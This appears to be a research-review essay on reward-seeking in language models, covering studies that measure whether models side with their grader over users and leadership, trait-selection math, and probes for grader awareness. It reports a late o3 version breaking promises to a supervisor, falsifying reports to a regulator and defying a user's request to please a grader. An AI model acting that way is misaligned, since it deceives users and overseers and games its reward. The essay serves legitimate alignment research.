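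These results may also apply to how models represent individual people, though Chan and colleagues did not test this. Most people are rarely mentioned in the training data, but someone who appears in a document tends to appear in it repeatedly. A model would then do better to infer what a person wants from the document than to store the wishes of everyone it has read about.

### The second environment

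Developers train a language model first on text, then on reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second network trained to predict people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for example by running tests on the model's code. The process that assigns the reward is called the grader.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on reward as adding a second ecology of tasks to that of predicting text. A distinction that makes little difference to predicting text may then become useful. For example, tracking what a program will check in its answer does little to help a model predict ordinary text, but it may help the model earn reward.

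In an early study of how feedback affects a model's internal activity, Luke Marks and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on simple kinds of feedback, such as a score for positive sentiment, and used probes to estimate the feedback from that activity. The probes could show how well the activity reflected the feedback, but not whether the models were aiming for a high score.

### Whom o3 sided with

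As long as a grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that tries to help users. For the same reason, researchers couldn't tell during training whether a CoinRun agent was seeking the coin or just running right. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) tested whether a language model was trying to satisfy its grader or help its users by changing what it believed about the grader.

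A model is called reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a well-known game-playing agent that steered a boat in circles to collect points. The agent was hacking its reward without having any concept of reward. Conversely, a model might decide not to cheat on a coding test only because it expects the grader to notice. That model is reward-seeking, although it does what its designers intended.

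The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that presented the grader's preference as a fact. They did this rather than state the preference in the prompt because a capable model may not believe the prompt, or may recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want. The documents described what the grader or the users preferred but not how AI models respond, so that the model couldn't copy the behaviour.

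Teaching the model a single preference was not enough. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes a model that the team trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When the model learned that a fictional EU law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership supported the law and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that adopts the style the grader favours may believe that users like that style too.

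The researchers therefore gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. They taught one copy of the model that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the alternative, and taught a second copy the reverse. Their measure is

gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when users prefer it

If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that always sides with users would have a negative gap. The choice of style, such as single or double quotation marks, did not affect whether a program was correct.

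To check the measure, the team trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to hack their rewards. This training had raised gpt-oss-120b's average gap from 33 to 86 points. Kimi K2.5's gap changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had absorbed the hacking less deeply.

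Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader against both users and the company's leadership. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so o3 had not simply become more responsive to every authority.

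A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't complete the task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

| What the model had learned the grader rewards | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
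|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as after learning that the grader rewards completion. The difference between the two conditions therefore arose because the documents made the model more honest when they said that the grader rewards honesty. This is still troubling, because it suggests that the model kept its promises when it expected honesty to be rewarded, even though it had learned that the leadership wanted the task completed.

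These results cover one run of one model, mostly on coding tasks, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried and failed to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR. RLVR therefore doesn't seem to make every model side with its grader. Perhaps o3 had more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3, or a clearer representation of its grader.

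The late version of o3 looks like the failure of Wentworth's second step. The model had learned enough about how scoring works to aim for the score directly.

### Why variety might help the grader

Moving a few of the coins in CoinRun made agents run past them less often, because running past a coin then lost reward. Varied tasks don't correct reward-seeking in this way, because the grader's judgement is the reward. A model that predicts that judgement correctly loses no reward by following it, whatever the task.

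Variety in training may even make reward-seeking more likely. Testing this requires measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for doing so, called Trait Selection Decomposition.

The basic idea of selection among traits comes from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which describes how the average level z̄ of a trait changes:

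Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is the level of the trait in one of the model's answers, and w is how strongly training reinforces that answer. The first term is selection. If half the answers have a trait, and training gives those answers a weight of 1.5 and the rest 0.5, the covariance is 0.25 and the trait's share rises from 50% to 75%. The second term covers changes in the trait as it is passed on. A trait can spread without causing the reward, as long as it accompanies something that does.

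The study tracked features inside a language model as it trained on school mathematics problems. In an experiment that isolated selection, a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether the feature rose or fell, though the size of the change varied. The equation accurately accounted for the changes.

The hypothesis that more varied training favours reward-seeking comes from an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on a task-specific skill. Both kinds of attempt can eventually reach a perfect score, so reward-seeking has to become more common while it still has an advantage.

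A simplified version shows how this race works. Suppose 1% of attempts involve reasoning about reward, and these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 30% of the time. If each round of training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success, the odds of reward-seeking double every round, until the task-specific skill catches up:

| Rounds until the skill catches up | Share of attempts that involve reward-seeking |
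|---|---|
| 3 | 7% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 10 | 91% |

If the total number of attempts is fixed, adding environments leaves fewer attempts for each, so skills that work in only one environment improve more slowly. Practice at working out what a grader will reward can carry over between environments, so it continues to accumulate. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to become dominant.

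The result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and that it transfers at least as well as the specific skills. The model also treats the two kinds of skill as independent, which its author considers unrealistic. One reader objected that there is little reason to learn reward-seeking if it only works by drawing on the specific skill in each environment. The reader also pointed out that arithmetic generalises well but has nothing to do with seeking reward.

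Seeking reward and working out what the user wants are both strategies that work in almost every training environment. Variety in training should therefore favour both over narrow habits. It favours reward-seeking over helpfulness only if some graders reward things that users don't want, so improving the graders might matter more than reducing the variety.

### Reading users and graders from a model's activity

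A model can side with the grader and still represent the user. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks a late version of o3 for a random odd number, while a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4. It could hardly have described the conflict without representing both the request and the grader's preference. Training seems to have changed which of the two guided its answer.

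A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, so its written reasoning may not reveal the belief. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have looked for such beliefs in the models' internal activity. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

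Anthropic found that linear probes on Claude Fable 5 could distinguish environments that were easy to exploit for reward from harder ones, and that the distinction became clearer during training. When the researchers steered the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, which is evidence that it used the representation.

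Højmark and colleagues expect capable models to represent users, graders and developers as distinct parties, because each has a different role in the model's situation. They call these concepts natural abstractions, echoing Wentworth's argument. But Wentworth hoped that human values would be easier for a model to represent than the process that scores it. If a model represents both equally well, human values lose that advantage, and the reward may determine whether the model follows them or the scoring process.

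Nobody seems to have measured how a model's representations of what the user wants and what the grader rewards both change during a single training run. One could probe successive versions of the model for each representation, using tasks where the two differ, and then intervene on each to see how the answers change. If what the user wants stayed as easy to decode but intervening on that representation affected the answers less over time, the model would have kept the concept but come to rely on it less.
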